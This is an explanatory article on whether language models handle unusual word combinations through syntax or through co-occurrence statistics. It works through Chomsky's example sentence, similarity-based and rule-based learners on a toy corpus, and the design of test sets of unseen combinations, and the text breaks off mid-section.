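# Do language models handle unusual word combinations through syntax or through co-occurrence statistics?

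## What the question asks and why unusual combinations matter

"The doctor treats the patient" and "the patient treats the doctor" contain the same five words, and only their order shows who is treating whom. Sentences like the first are far more common in English text. Suppose a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which assigns probabilities to sequences of words, reads the first sentence and correctly names the doctor as the one giving treatment. It may have used grammar, since the noun before the verb is the subject in an English sentence of this form. Or it may have ignored word order and relied on the fact that doctors usually do the treating. The second sentence can distinguish these explanations, because a model using grammar would name the patient, while a model relying on the usual association would still name the doctor.

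That is why researchers who study how language models work are interested in unusual word combinations. They ask whether models handle these through syntax, the way a language arranges words into sentences, or through statistics about which words tend to occur together. A model can rely partly on each, so the question has a definite answer only for a particular model on a particular task. For instance, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* whether training on word prediction is enough to produce internal representations of who acts on whom.

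### How word prediction rewards both

Developers build a language model mostly by having it predict words. They feed it a stretch of text, and the model outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary as the next one. An automatic procedure then nudges the model's internal numbers so that the word that actually came next would have received a higher probability. The name for this stage is pre-training, as CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction* explains. Probabilities for single words also give a probability for a whole sentence, by multiplication:

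P(w₁ … w_N) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_N | w₁ … w_N₋₁)

A language model calculates the probability of a text by multiplying together the probability of each word given all the words before it. Pre-training raises this product for the text in the training data. The formula has no term for grammar or word association, and pre-training reinforces anything that improves the prediction.

"Patient" is a good guess for the word after "the doctor treats the", and a model can make that guess just from how often "patient" appears near "doctor". But after "the doctors who treated the patient", the next word could be "were" but not "was", even though the singular noun "patient" comes right before it. A model does better in this case if it links the verb to its subject, "doctors".

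The second sort of case affects the average score less than one might expect. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) tested how well GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, could predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) when it had to weigh the possible orders of the preceding tokens because their true order was unknown. With seven unordered tokens, accuracy fell by only about 2% compared with fully ordered text, so the unordered words carry nearly all the information needed for the prediction. But GPT-2 had to be quite sensitive to order to use that information. In 83% of cases it gave the true order the highest probability of the 5,040 possible orders, and its predictions quickly got worse when the experimenters substituted a random order. The result mostly reflects a property of English, which is that the words of a typical sentence largely determine their order,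 so the order adds little information.

### The terms, on a four-sentence corpus

Bailly and Gábor (2020), in *Emergence of Syntax Needs Minimal Supervision*, use a corpus small enough to inspect by eye:

- cats eat rats
- rats fear cats
- mathematicians prove theorems
- doctors heal wounds

Shuffling the words of every sentence in every possible way separates two kinds of information: which words tend to occur near each other, and the order in which they occur. After shuffling, "mathematicians", "prove" and "theorems" still occur together, as do the medical words and the animal words, but the noun-verb-noun pattern is lost. "Cats rats fear" combines words that occur together but breaks this pattern, while "Wounds eat theorems" follows the pattern with words that have never occurred together.

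*Co-occurrence statistics* are counts, or probabilities based on counts, of how often words appear together in a sentence or window of training text. In the small corpus, "doctors" and "wounds" co-occur once, and "doctors" and "theorems" never do. Researchers choose the window size. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) counted within chunks of 512 tokens and compared those counts with how well models linked words in child-directed speech to the surroundings the speech referred to. The models relied on surface co-occurrence early in training, but their later improvements diverged from the counts. So a model's reliance on co-occurrence can change during training.

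A model *uses syntax* if its output depends on grammatical arrangement (which word is subject, object or modifier) in a way that carries over to other words. A model may be using syntax if it identifies the patient as the one giving treatment in "the patient treats the doctor" and the onion as the one doing the chopping in "the onion chopped the chef". The definition requires carrying over to other words because a model could store that "doctor", "treats" and "patient" often come in that order. It would then be sensitive to the order of those three words, but this would not help it interpret the onion sentence.

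An *unseen combination* is a grammatical combination of words that each occur in the training text but never occur together in the relation being tested. "Wounds eat theorems" is an example for the small corpus. Words that often share a sentence can still form an unseen combination. If a training text contains "the doctor treats the patient" a thousand times but never describes a patient treating a doctor, then "the patient treats the doctor" is unseen.

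The *generalisation gap* is a model's performance on an in-distribution test set minus its performance on an unseen-combination test set. An *in-distribution test set* consists of new items from the same distribution as the training data, such as articles held back from a newspaper corpus used for training. An *unseen-combination test set* consists of familiar words in combinations that are absent or very rare in the training data, such as "the patient treated the doctor". A model that scores 95% on the first set and 70% on the second has a gap of 25 percentage points.

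A high score on familiar material is weak evidence of how much worse a model does on unfamiliar combinations. *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence* (2026) includes a test with a recurrent network of only 40 hidden units, trained on six artificial grammars. Both models in the comparison scored perfectly on regular vocabulary they had directly observed. Those scores do not measure the harder task, which was to judge two words compatible from their separate histories when the pair had never occurred.

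### Unseen words, implausible sentences and ungrammatical ones

It is easy to confuse an unseen combination with three other things that also look strange on the page.

An unseen word, such as an invented verb, never appeared in the model's training data, so the model must infer from context what sort of word it is. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore uses invented words alongside familiar English to separate generalisation from memorised features of the language. An unseen combination consists of words that each appeared often in training, but never together. The linguist Tal Linzen, in *Successes and Failures of Compositionally in Neural Networks for Language*, calls the use of a familiar word in a new context lexical generalisation and distinguishes it from structural generalisation, which requires new combinations of familiar sentence structures.

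An implausible sentence describes something unlikely to happen. "The patient treats the doctor" is both somewhat implausible and rare, so an experiment that used it would have trouble separating the effects of the two properties. But a sentence can have one without the other. "The beekeeper thanked the ophthalmologist" is plausible and may never have appeared in any training data, while "pigs fly" is impossible and common. Dagan, Lee and Pereira point out in *Similarity-Based Models of Word Cooccurrence Probabilities* that many word combinations are too infrequent to occur in any given corpus, so plausible combinations are often missing.

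An ungrammatical sentence can use common words and contain a common mistake. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the example "the key to the cabinets are on the table". People make this mistake so often that the sentence is almost certainly more likely to occur than a grammatical sentence about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole.

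Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, put the distinction into a formula. The probability of a string of words s depends on the message m that someone wants to express and on whether they express it grammatically (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0):

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), summed over all m and g

A sentence can therefore be improbable because few people want to express its message or because it contains an error, and we can't tell which from the total alone. GPT-2 gives the grammatical "the moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "the moon emerge", presumably because people on Earth mostly write about one moon. Hu and colleagues defend comparing only sentences with nearly the same message, so that P(m) roughly cancels.

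Not everyone accepts that remedy. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) found that models assigned even lower probabilities to semantically odd sentences than to ungrammatical ones. They concluded that probability differences alone cannot establish what a model represents about syntax. The formula predicts their finding, since odd messages have a low P(m). Researchers still disagree about how much a comparison between closely matched sentences can show.

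A model can correctly give "the patient treats the doctor" a low probability, because patients rarely treat doctors. But it would be wrong if, given that sentence, it identified the doctor as the one giving treatment.

### "Colorless green ideas" and the statistical reply

The argument is much older than today's models. *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956), by the linguist Noam Chomsky, contains the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously". He wrote that it is grammatical, though perhaps no pair of its words had ever occurred together. The better-known version is in *Syntactic Structures* (1957), where he presents the sentence alongside its reversal, "furiously sleep ideas green colorless".

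Chomsky reasoned that neither string, nor any part of either, is likely to have occurred in English before, so a statistical model of grammar must reject both as equally remote from English. But English speakers read the grammatical one with normal sentence intonation and the other like a list of unrelated words, and they remember the grammatical one more easily. He concluded that being grammatical cannot be the same as being statistically close to English. He also noted that a speaker may never have encountered either "whale" or "of" after "I saw a fragile", yet knows at once which of them can follow.

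The weak step is the one from "never occurred" to "equally remote". Fernando Pereira, in *Formal grammar and information theory*, argued in 2000 that it holds only for a model whose probabilities are raw relative frequencies, so that anything unseen gets zero. Statisticians already had methods for reserving some probability for unseen events, and one of them appeared in print in 1953. Pereira also built a counterexample. His model predicts each word y from the previous word x by way of a hidden class c:

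P(y | x) = Σ P(y | c) × P(c | x), summed over 16 classes

Even if "green ideas" never occurs in the training text, the model still gives a word like "ideas" a fairly high probability after "green," because it groups words into classes by what tends to follow them. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a table of word pairs has 100 million entries, while the 16-class model has only about 320,000 numbers to learn. After training on newspaper text, it gave Chomsky's sentence a probability about 200,000 times that of the same words in reverse order.

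Pereira's result refutes the claim about equal remoteness, but not everything Chomsky argued. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) calls that claim clearly false, since most language models prefer the grammatical order. In a footnote, Chomsky had already doubted that sequences of word classes would be enough, because a string can begin like one good sentence and end like another without being a sentence itself. His example is "the man who … are here", where a verb phrase of any length fills the gap. A model that looks back only one word cannot detect the clash between "man" and "are". Present-day models look back much further, so experiments are needed to show whether they detect it.

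Another of Chomsky's predictions has held up better. He wrote that if strings are ranked by how closely they approximate English, grammatical and ungrammatical ones will be scattered throughout the list. Hu and colleagues pooled sentences from five English datasets and tried to separate the grammatical from the ungrammatical using probabilities from GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B. On a scale where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation, none of the probability measures they tried scored above 0.75. In pairs of sentences that differed only slightly, the same models gave a higher probability to the grammatical one about 80% of the time.

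Success on an unseen combination shows that a model is not just looking up combinations it has stored. It does not establish that the model uses syntax in any rich sense, because even a very simple model, such as Pereira's with its 16 classes, can generalise from words that behave alike. Later experimenters, who built whole test sets modelled on Chomsky's sentence by swapping content words at random, have also had to account for this possibility.

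### Why the answer matters

Developers usually judge a language model on text that resembles its training data. One standard measure is perplexity, which is low when the model predicts such text well, but Bailly and Gábor note that lower perplexity need not mean better syntactic generalisation. This is because ordinary text can usually be understood without relying on syntax. In *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) took verbs with their subjects and objects from real sentences, removed the grammatical marking, and showed people each verb with its two nouns in random order. English speakers identified the noun doing the action about 89% of the time, and Russian speakers about 87%. A neural network with a similar task reached a median of 87% across 30 languages. Grammar was therefore necessary in at most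 10–15% of clauses. This figure applies only to identifying the noun doing the action in clauses with two full nouns; working out a long sentence without grammar would be much harder.

Suppose a program ignores word order and guesses the agent as well as those English speakers did. It scores 89% on ordinary clauses, but zero on a test set containing only the clauses it gets wrong. Those clauses follow a pattern. Mahowald and colleagues observe that grammar is crucial for describing human interactions in which either person could have acted on the other ("Ray helped Lu"), and for describing unexpected events.

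Linzen describes a similar failure in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. After further training to judge whether one sentence follows from another, BERT always answered that "the lawyer advised the judge" implies "the judge advised the lawyer", because the sentences share all their words. Newer models may well do better on this pair, but a good average score on familiar text would not show that they do. Nor would it show that a model can handle situations its training data did not cover, where familiar associations may mislead.

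To find out which explanation holds for a given model, researchers first work out what each one predicts, then build a test set of combinations the model has not seen. Next they test pretrained models, then train small models on text whose co-occurrences they control and check what information a model uses. They can judge what a drop in performance shows only after these steps.

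## Turning the two explanations into different predictions

"Syntax or co-occurrence" sounds like a choice between two explanations, but at least five kinds of learner fit under those names, and they behave differently. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, described three of them before testing BERT on subject-verb agreement, the rule by which "the section adds" is correct and "the section add" is not. Their list leaves out two learners that work from counts and can still get an unseen combination right. All five are:

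- A *lookup learner*, which stores only the word combinations it has seen and how often it saw them.
- An *association learner*, which stores how often words share a sentence and ignores their order.
- A *similarity-based learner*, which estimates an unseen combination from seen combinations of words with similar contexts.
- A *rule learner*, which sorts words into categories such as "singular noun" and applies a rule to the categories, whatever the words are.
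- A *noisy rule learner*, which applies the same rule but sometimes puts a word in the wrong category.

A real model is probably a mixture. The idealised learners are useful because anyone can work out in advance exactly what each would do.

### A corpus of 30 sentences

Suppose the whole training text consists of these sentences, with invented counts:

| Sentence | Count |
|---|---|
| the doctor treats the patient | 8 |
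| the nurse treats the patient | 6 |
| the doctor thanks the nurse | 2 |
| the nurse thanks the doctor | 4 |
| the patient thanks the doctor | 5 |
| the patient thanks the nurse | 5 |

"Patient" is the subject of ten sentences, all with the verb "thanks". It is never the subject of "treats", even though the two words appear together in 14 sentences. We can therefore compare the probability each learner assigns to "treats" after "the patient".

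The lookup learner divides the number of times it saw the pair by the number of times "patient" was a subject, which gives 0/10 = 0. It also gives zero to "the patient treat", so it can't choose between the right verb form and the wrong one. Wei and colleagues included a baseline that had memorised subject-verb pairs, and it got exactly 50% of the unseen pairs wrong. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) describes the same weakness in early language models built on tables of memorised word combinations, which could not capture the analogy between "Anna likes cats" and "Lily loves dogs".

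The association learner does much better, but only because it ignores who treats whom. Of the 24 sentences that contain "patient", 14 also contain "treats", so its estimate is 14/24 = 0.58. That is higher than its estimate for "thanks" (0.42), although the patients in this corpus never treat anyone. It must also give the same answer about who does the treating in "the patient treats the doctor" and "the doctor treats the patient", so it gets one of the two wrong.

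For the rule learner, any noun can be the subject of either verb, and the noun before the verb names the one who acts. The new sentence is therefore grammatical, and the patient does the treating. The rule doesn't supply a probability, but the simplest estimate is the overall frequency of "treats", 14/30 = 0.47, whichever noun comes first. The noisy rule learner might sometimes mistake "patient" for the adjective, as in "a patient teacher". If this happens 10% of the time and leaves the sentence without a subject, the probability drops to 0.9 × 0.47 = 0.42.

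The similarity-based learner needs a formula. Dagan and colleagues estimate the probability of a word w₂ (here the verb) given a word w₁ (the noun) by looking at other words w₁′ that resemble w₁:

P_SIM(w₂ | w₁) = Σ W(w₁, w₁′) × P(w₂ | w₁′) / Σ W(w₁, w₁′), with both sums over the words most similar to w₁

This is a weighted average, and the weight W is larger for more similar words. The only evidence of similarity is the company that words keep. One of the measures that Dagan and colleagues tried adds up the differences between two nouns' verb probabilities:

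L(w₁, w₁′) = Σ |P(w₂ | w₁) − P(w₂ | w₁′)|, summed over all w₂

L is 0 for two nouns with identical verb probabilities and 2 for nouns that have no verb in common. The weight is then W = (2 − L)^β, where the experimenter chooses β, and a higher β gives the closest words more influence. With β = 1, the corpus yields:

| Noun | P(treats) | P(thanks) | L from "patient" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
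| doctor | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| nurse | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

P_SIM(treats | patient) = (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) / (0.4 + 0.8) = 0.67

"Nurse" has twice the weight of "doctor" because nurses, like patients, do more of the thanking. With β = 4, close to the values that worked best for this measure in Dagan and colleagues' experiments, the estimate is 0.61, nearly the figure for nurses alone.

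The full method still has to convert the 0.67 into a final probability. It slightly lowers the estimates for verbs it has seen after "patient" and uses the similarity scores to divide the freed probability among the unseen verbs. If it freed 5%, "treats" would get all of it here because it is the only unseen verb. With a larger vocabulary, unseen verbs with higher scores would get more.

So four of the five learners give the unseen pair some probability, each for a different reason. If a model does the same, that rules out only the lookup learner.

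Dagan and colleagues showed that the similarity-based learner also works on real text. They took verbs and their objects from 44 million words of newswire and tested only pairs that were absent from the training portion. For each noun, the program had to pick which of two verbs had really taken it as an object. Lookup tied on every item, so its error rate was exactly 50%. Using each verb's overall frequency didn't help either (51–52% errors), because the experimenters had paired verbs of similar frequency. The similarity-based methods performed almost 40% better. But the task was to choose the likelier combination, and both verbs are usually grammatical with the noun, so a pure rule learner would have had to guess.

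### What each learner predicts

The next table covers a grammar test in which the learner must choose the verb form that fits the subject, such as "treats" or "treat". "Shuffled words" means the tester scrambles the test sentence, and "rare words" means the noun or verb occurs only a few times in training.

| Learner | Seen combinations | Unseen combinations | Shuffled words | Rare words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
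| Lookup learner | Correct | Chance | Chance | Correct if it saw the pair, otherwise chance |
| Association learner | Picks the form that shares more sentences with the noun, right or wrong | The same | No change | Unreliable, because the counts are small |
| Similarity-based learner | Correct | Correct if similar nouns occurred with the right form | Chance, if it counts subjects and objects separately | Worse, because it has few contexts to compare |
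| Rule learner | Correct | Correct | Chance | No change |
| Noisy rule learner | Mostly correct | As good as on seen pairs of equally common words | Chance | More errors, on words it has put in the wrong category |

Shuffling the words distinguishes the association learner from the others, because it is the only one certain to do as well without word order as with it. Unseen combinations distinguish the lookup learner. Rare words should not affect a perfect rule learner, but they can lower the performance of all the others.

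Dagan and colleagues' data show that word similarity becomes less reliable when there is little evidence. The nouns closest to "guy" in their corpus included "man", "doctor" and "girl". When they deleted every verb-object pair that occurred only once, "reason", "break" and "ball" replaced those three in the top ten, and all the similarity-based methods made more errors. Pairs that occur only once may be most of the evidence for a rare noun.

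The noisy rule learner can look like a lookup learner unless the test matches the frequencies of the individual words in seen and unseen pairs. Unseen pairs tend to contain rarer words, and those are the words this learner misclassifies. It will then score lower on unseen pairs, even though it applies the same rule whether or not a pair has occurred before. Wei and colleagues used a more direct check. If a model is a noisy rule learner, its agreement errors should occur on words whose number (singular or plural) it also gets wrong when tested separately. They concluded that BERT came closest to this learner, though it did not fit perfectly.

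### Where similarity and rules agree

The similarity-based learner and the rule learner are the hardest pair to separate. Predicting the verb after "the patient" shows why, once the corpus also includes plural subjects, as in "the doctors treat the patient" and "the nurses thank the doctor". "Patient" has occurred as the subject of "thanks", while "doctors" and "nurses" have occurred only with "treat" and "thank". The plural nouns therefore share no verb form with "patient", so L = 2 and their weight is zero. The estimate draws only on "doctor" and "nurse", which never came before "treat", so the similarity-based learner gives "treats" a probability of 0.67 and "treat" a probability of 0.

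The co-occurrence learner gets agreement right on an unseen noun-verb pair without representing number, because singular nouns share verb forms with other singular nouns. The rule learner gives the same answer for a noun like "patient" because the noun is singular. Both learners score 100% on a test made only of such items.

In real text, the match would be less exact. Past-tense forms such as "thanked" follow both singular and plural nouns, so "doctors" would get some weight and add some probability to "treat". A similarity-based learner should therefore make more mistakes with nouns that mostly occur with past-tense verbs, while a rule learner that has learned a noun's number should not.

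Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, make this a general criticism of earlier research. Agreement is so regular that rules and analogies with stored examples predict the same behaviour, so a model's success on it is not evidence that the model uses rules. They instead studied how English turns adjectives into nouns, which is regular for some adjective endings ("selfishness", never "selfishity") and variable for others. They invented 50 adjectives for each of four endings and recorded whether GPT-J, a language model with public training data, preferred "-ity" or "-ness". Then they fitted two kinds of simpler model to the same training data. One kind infers rules, and the other stores every example and picks the outcome whose examples most resemble the new word.

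For the regular endings "-able" and "-ish", the analogical and rule models matched GPT-J's choices equally often (89.3% for "-able" and 99.7% for "-ish"). For the variable ending "-ous", the best analogical model matched 70.3% of choices and the best rule model 65.7%. For "-ive", the figures were 68.8% and 66.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. These results are modest evidence for analogy.

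Hofmann and colleagues put more weight on a second result. GPT-J preferred the attested noun to its unattested rival more strongly when the attested noun was common, even for the most regular endings. They argue that frequency would not matter if the model used a rule, since a rule generates the noun afresh each time. But pre-training rewards accurate word frequencies, so a model that had the rule would presumably learn them too, and its probabilities would reflect both. The frequency effect therefore rules out a model that uses only the rule, but it is less clear that it rules out anything else. The finding is also about word formation, so it may not hold for sentences.

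A better way to separate the two explanations is to add training examples that bear on the rule but don't resemble the test item. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) does this with coloured shapes. Suppose a learner sees that a red circle is a "dax" and a blue square is not, and must then classify a red square. The red square shares its colour with one example and its shape with the other, so a learner that goes by similarity is undecided. Adding a blue circle that is not a dax leaves this learner undecided, because the blue circle has nothing in common with the red square. But a rule learner can infer from the added example that shape doesn't matter, and answers "dax", as people typically do. With only a red circle and a blue circle as examples, both learners would have said "dax", so the test could not have distinguished them.

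Psychologists have argued for decades about how deep this distinction goes. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, locate it in how a learner matches stored information with a new item. For instance, a word either is or isn't a singular noun, but it can resemble "nurse" to any degree. Tenenbaum regards rules and similarity as special cases of a single Bayesian learner, whose generalisations look rule-like in some situations and similarity-like in others. If he is right, finding both patterns in one language model would not show that it contains two mechanisms.

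### Telling permitted pairs from barred ones

Similarity can make unseen pairs look acceptable, but it can also distinguish the pairs the grammar permits from those it bars. Yanzhe Zhao showed this with artificial languages in *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence*. Each language has 12 determiners (words like "the"), 36 nouns and 12 continuation words, divided among three categories. A determiner is compatible only with nouns of its own category, much as German articles depend on a noun's gender. Nine of the nouns never follow a determiner in training, so none of their 108 possible pairings with determiners occurs. The grammar permits a third of these pairings and bars the rest.

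All 108 have a count of zero, so lookup is useless. But determiners and nouns are both followed by continuation words, and these usually reveal the category. Zhao's score for a determiner D and a noun N compares what tends to follow each:

S(D, N) = Σ [P(u | D) − P(u)] × [P(u | N) − P(u)] / P(u), summed over all continuations u

Each bracket measures how much more often u follows the word than it occurs overall. The product is positive if D and N both raise the probability of u or both lower it. Dividing by P(u) gives more weight to rare continuations.

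In a simplified case, each of the three categories is always followed by its own single continuation, and each continuation makes up a third of the total. For a determiner and noun of the same category, the matching continuation contributes (2/3 × 2/3)/(1/3) = 4/3 and the other two contribute 1/3 each, so the score is 2. For a determiner and noun of different categories, the score is −1. The difference is 3, the number of categories. In general, with K equally common categories and a fraction ε of continuations chosen regardless of category, the expected difference is K(1 − ε)². For K = 3 and ε = 0.2, this predicts 1.92, and Zhao's simulations gave 1.90.

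Zhao measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen permitted pair scores higher than a randomly chosen barred one. Guessing would give 0.5. Averaged over 30 languages, the AUC reached 0.945 after only 120 training sentences and 1.000 after 700. When Zhao scrambled the continuations across sentences but kept the determiner-noun counts the same, the AUC after 120 sentences fell to 0.512, so the information must have come from the shared continuations. Two simpler ways of comparing continuations did about as well, so the result depends little on the exact formula.

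The supplement lists the models that failed. A memory of direct pairs scored 0.500. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small neural network that reads a sentence word by word, scored 0.556. A tied-embedding GRU, which uses the same word representations for input and output, scored 0.484. The comparison with the formula isn't quite even, because Zhao trained the two networks on only six languages, and because the formula is designed to compare determiners and nouns through their continuations, while a network has to learn to do this. So the counts contain enough information to sort permitted pairs from barred ones, but a model trained to predict words won't necessarily extract it.

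The score also makes the two explanations harder to separate. Zhao's formula consists entirely of co-occurrence statistics, but it uses syntax in a small way, since it records which word fills which position and generalizes to new pairs.

### Models that can only add

Some learners cannot do this, however much data they get. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) prove a limit for kernel models, which keep a fixed internal representation of the input and learn only how to weight it. Their proof assumes that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. "Doctor treats" and "nurse treats" share one component. Under this assumption, "doctor" is as similar to "nurse" as it is to "doctors".

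Under this assumption, the model's output is always a sum. It has a value for each component and a value for each combination of components that occurred together in training. For a noun and a verb that occurred together, the output is

f(noun, verb) = f₁(noun) + f₂(verb) + f₁₂(noun, verb)

The last term can take any value, so the model can learn any training set perfectly. For an unseen pair, that term is missing and only f₁(noun) + f₂(verb) remains. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity. With three components, the sum also includes values for partial combinations seen in training. In the 30-sentence corpus, "the patient treats the doctor" would get a value for each of the three words in its position, plus one for "patient" as subject with "doctor" as object, because "the patient thanks the doctor" occurred.

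Addition is enough for some tasks, but not for deciding whether two things belong to the same class. Agreement has this form if a model receives a noun and a verb and must say whether their numbers match. Suppose the output should be positive for a match and negative for a mismatch, and that none of these pairs occurred in training:

- f₁(patient) + f₂(treats) > 0
- f₁(patients) + f₂(treat) > 0
- f₁(patient) + f₂(treat) < 0
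- f₁(patients) + f₂(treats) < 0

The two matching pairs must give a positive total, and the two mismatched pairs a negative one. But both totals are sums of the same four values, so they are always equal, and no choice of values can make one positive and the other negative.

The theorem's assumption doesn't hold for the similarity-based learner, which has learned from the data that "patient" is more like "nurse" than like "patients". Language models also learn their word representations during training, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly either. Lippl and Stachenfeld tested networks that learn their own representations, but they used images and did not test large language models. On tasks that addition can solve, a purely additive model predicted the networks' responses well. For test design, the implication is that if adding up one value per word gives the right answer to every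 unseen combination, a model can succeed without a rule or any information about which words are alike.

Even when addition is the right method, these models can fall short on new combinations. In one task the model must add the hidden values of two items. The correct answer for a new pair is v₁ + v₂, but the model gives m(v₁ + v₂), where

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

Here p is the number of item values that the training set combines with every other value, and S measures how strongly the representation encodes single items, with a maximum of ½. If p = 1 and S = 0.4, then m is 0.67, and a new pair worth 6 comes out as 4. The output is too low because the pair term f₁₂ supplied part of the output during training and is missing for new pairs, which Lippl and Stachenfeld call a memorisation leak. With p = 4 and the same S, m rises to 0.89. A model can therefore find the right rule and still do worse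 on unseen combinations, so a gap in performance is weak evidence that the model only looks up combinations it has seen.

### Whether the rule learner is the right standard

The table treats the perfect rule learner as the ideal and sensitivity to frequency as a defect. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, reject that standard. By a rule they mean a generalisation with open variables that any word of the right category can fill, regardless of frequency, similarity or context. They argue that the grammar of a human language is instead a large network of constructions, which are learned pairings of a form with a function. Some constructions are single words, some are very abstract, and many are in between, with slots that accept certain fillers more readily than others.

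Weissweiler and colleagues give the example of "X is the new Y". Speakers freely make new sentences with it, such as "semiconductor chips are the new oil", but "orange is the new oil" is baffling, though it has nouns in the right places. Similarly, "three rest stops ago" is fine because "ago" makes the listener treat rest stops as a measure of time. People's judgments of sentences also come in degrees and vary with frequency, plausibility and context. If human grammar is like this, a language model that does better on common combinations than on rare ones may be behaving as people do. Weissweiler and colleagues therefore distrust tests that put random words into templates, because these tests assume that words in a slot are interchangeable, which is the point in dispute.

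A defender of abstract rules can accept most of the examples and reply that they concern what phrases mean and which ones sound natural. Agreement and subject position look different. The subject of "treats" is singular whether it is a doctor, a patient or an onion, and in "the onion treats the doctor" the onion does the treating, even though that is absurd. Weissweiler and colleagues allow for such cases, saying that a fully abstract, context-free rule, if one exists, can count as a fully abstract construction. The two theories then predict the same thing for an unseen subject-verb pair.

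Frequency effects are harder for the defender to explain, but there are two possible answers. One is the noisy rule learner, in which frequency affects how well a learner knows a word's category but not the rule itself. The other comes from Zhao's theory, which distinguishes whether a grammar permits an expression from how often people use it. The rate of use of a permitted expression is the probability that the occasion for it arises, multiplied by the probability that a speaker then chooses it. Language models are trained to predict use, so their probabilities will vary with frequency even if they perfectly represent what the grammar permits.

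Some mixture of noise and usage would fit almost any result, so these answers could make the rule theory too easy to defend unless they make predictions of their own. The noisy rule explanation predicts that a model's agreement errors will coincide with errors about the words' categories. The usage explanation predicts that frequency effects should largely disappear when the test is about who treated whom instead of how probable the sentence is.

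Not every frequency effect is compatible with the constructionist view either. Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 native English speakers about the study's invented adjectives. The speakers' choices were closest to those of an analogical model that counted each known word once, however common it was. That model agreed with the majority choice for 76% of the "-ive" adjectives and 64% of the "-ous" ones. GPT-J, whose choices looked more like those of a model that counts every occurrence, agreed with people on 63% and 50%. GPT-4, a much larger model, agreed on only 44% and 40%. People and language models may both generalise by analogy, but frequent words seem to influence the models more than they influence people.

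## Building a test set of unseen combinations

"The patient treats the doctor" can expose a lookup learner only if the training text contains no examples of a patient treating anyone. Reading a 30-sentence corpus is enough to check this. For a model trained on billions of words, the experimenter must decide what counts as the same combination, search the training text for it, and write test sentences that are unusual in that one respect and otherwise ordinary.

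### Choosing the relation and the words

The experimenter first chooses what must be absent from the training text. This can be a specific pair, such as "patient" as the subject of "treats"; a word in a given position, such as "patient" as the subject of any verb; or a whole arrangement, such as a subject with a phrase like "on the table" attached. The choice affects which learners can succeed. If the training text lacks only the pair "patient treats", a similarity-based learner can generalize from "nurse treats". If "patient" is never a subject, this learner has to estimate how similar "patient" is to "nurse" from other positions. If no subject ever has a phrase attached, similarity between words is little help.

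The next step is to list words the model can already use, because otherwise it might fail for lack of vocabulary. A minimum count in the training text is a reasonable start, but it is safer to test each word in familiar sentences too. Dropping the words that fail also removes the ones on which a noisy rule learner makes its errors, so it's worth reporting results with and without them. *Compositional Linguistic Generalization in Artificial Neural Networks* (Kim, 2021) treats learning a word's grammatical category as a precondition for combining the word correctly, and tests it separately. The model learns two new words of different categories from sentences that reveal their categories. In new contexts, it must then give the word of the right category the higher probability.

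Pairing 500 nouns with 200 verbs gives 100,000 candidates, and most of them will be missing from any corpus. A rough calculation helps to sort them:

expected count = (times the noun is a subject) × (share of all subject-verb pairs that contain the verb)

If "beekeeper" is a subject 2,000 times and "thank" is the verb in one in 1,000 subject-verb pairs, the expected count for "beekeeper" with "thank" is two. A count of zero would arise by chance about 14% of the time, so the gap is probably accidental. If the expected count is 50 and the pair never appears, the combination is more likely to be odd or ungrammatical. Accidental gaps are the better source of test items because they yield plausible sentences.

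### Measuring how unseen a combination is

There are several ways to count, and they can disagree even on a training text of one sentence. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, use the example "alligators resemble crocodiles, and dolphins resemble sharks". Here is how two new sentences compare with it:

| Measure | "alligators resemble sharks" | "crocodiles resemble dolphins" |
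|---|---|---|
| The two nouns share a training sentence | Seen | Seen |
| Each noun with "resemble", as subject or object | Both seen | Both unseen |
| Two-word sequences | Both seen | Both unseen |
| Three-word sequence | Unseen | Unseen |

Counting how often two words appear in the same sentence takes the least computation of any measure. If two words never appear in the same sentence, they can't have appeared as subject and verb. But requiring a count of zero would exclude useful items like "the patient treats the doctor", whose words often appear together.

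Counting how often two words occur in a particular grammatical relation, such as subject and verb, fits the question best, but it requires a parser, a program that labels subjects, objects and modifiers. Counting n-grams, which are sequences of n words, doesn't require a parser but introduces other errors. "The doctor who saw the patient treats colds" adds to the count for "the patient treats", although the doctor does the treating. The same count misses "the patient quickly treats", although the relation between "patient" and "treats" is the one being counted.

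These counts sort combinations into seen and unseen. Similarity between co-occurrence vectors can show how far an unseen one is from the nearest seen one. A word's vector is its list of counts with other words, and a common measure of similarity is the cosine:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σuᵢ² × √Σvᵢ²)

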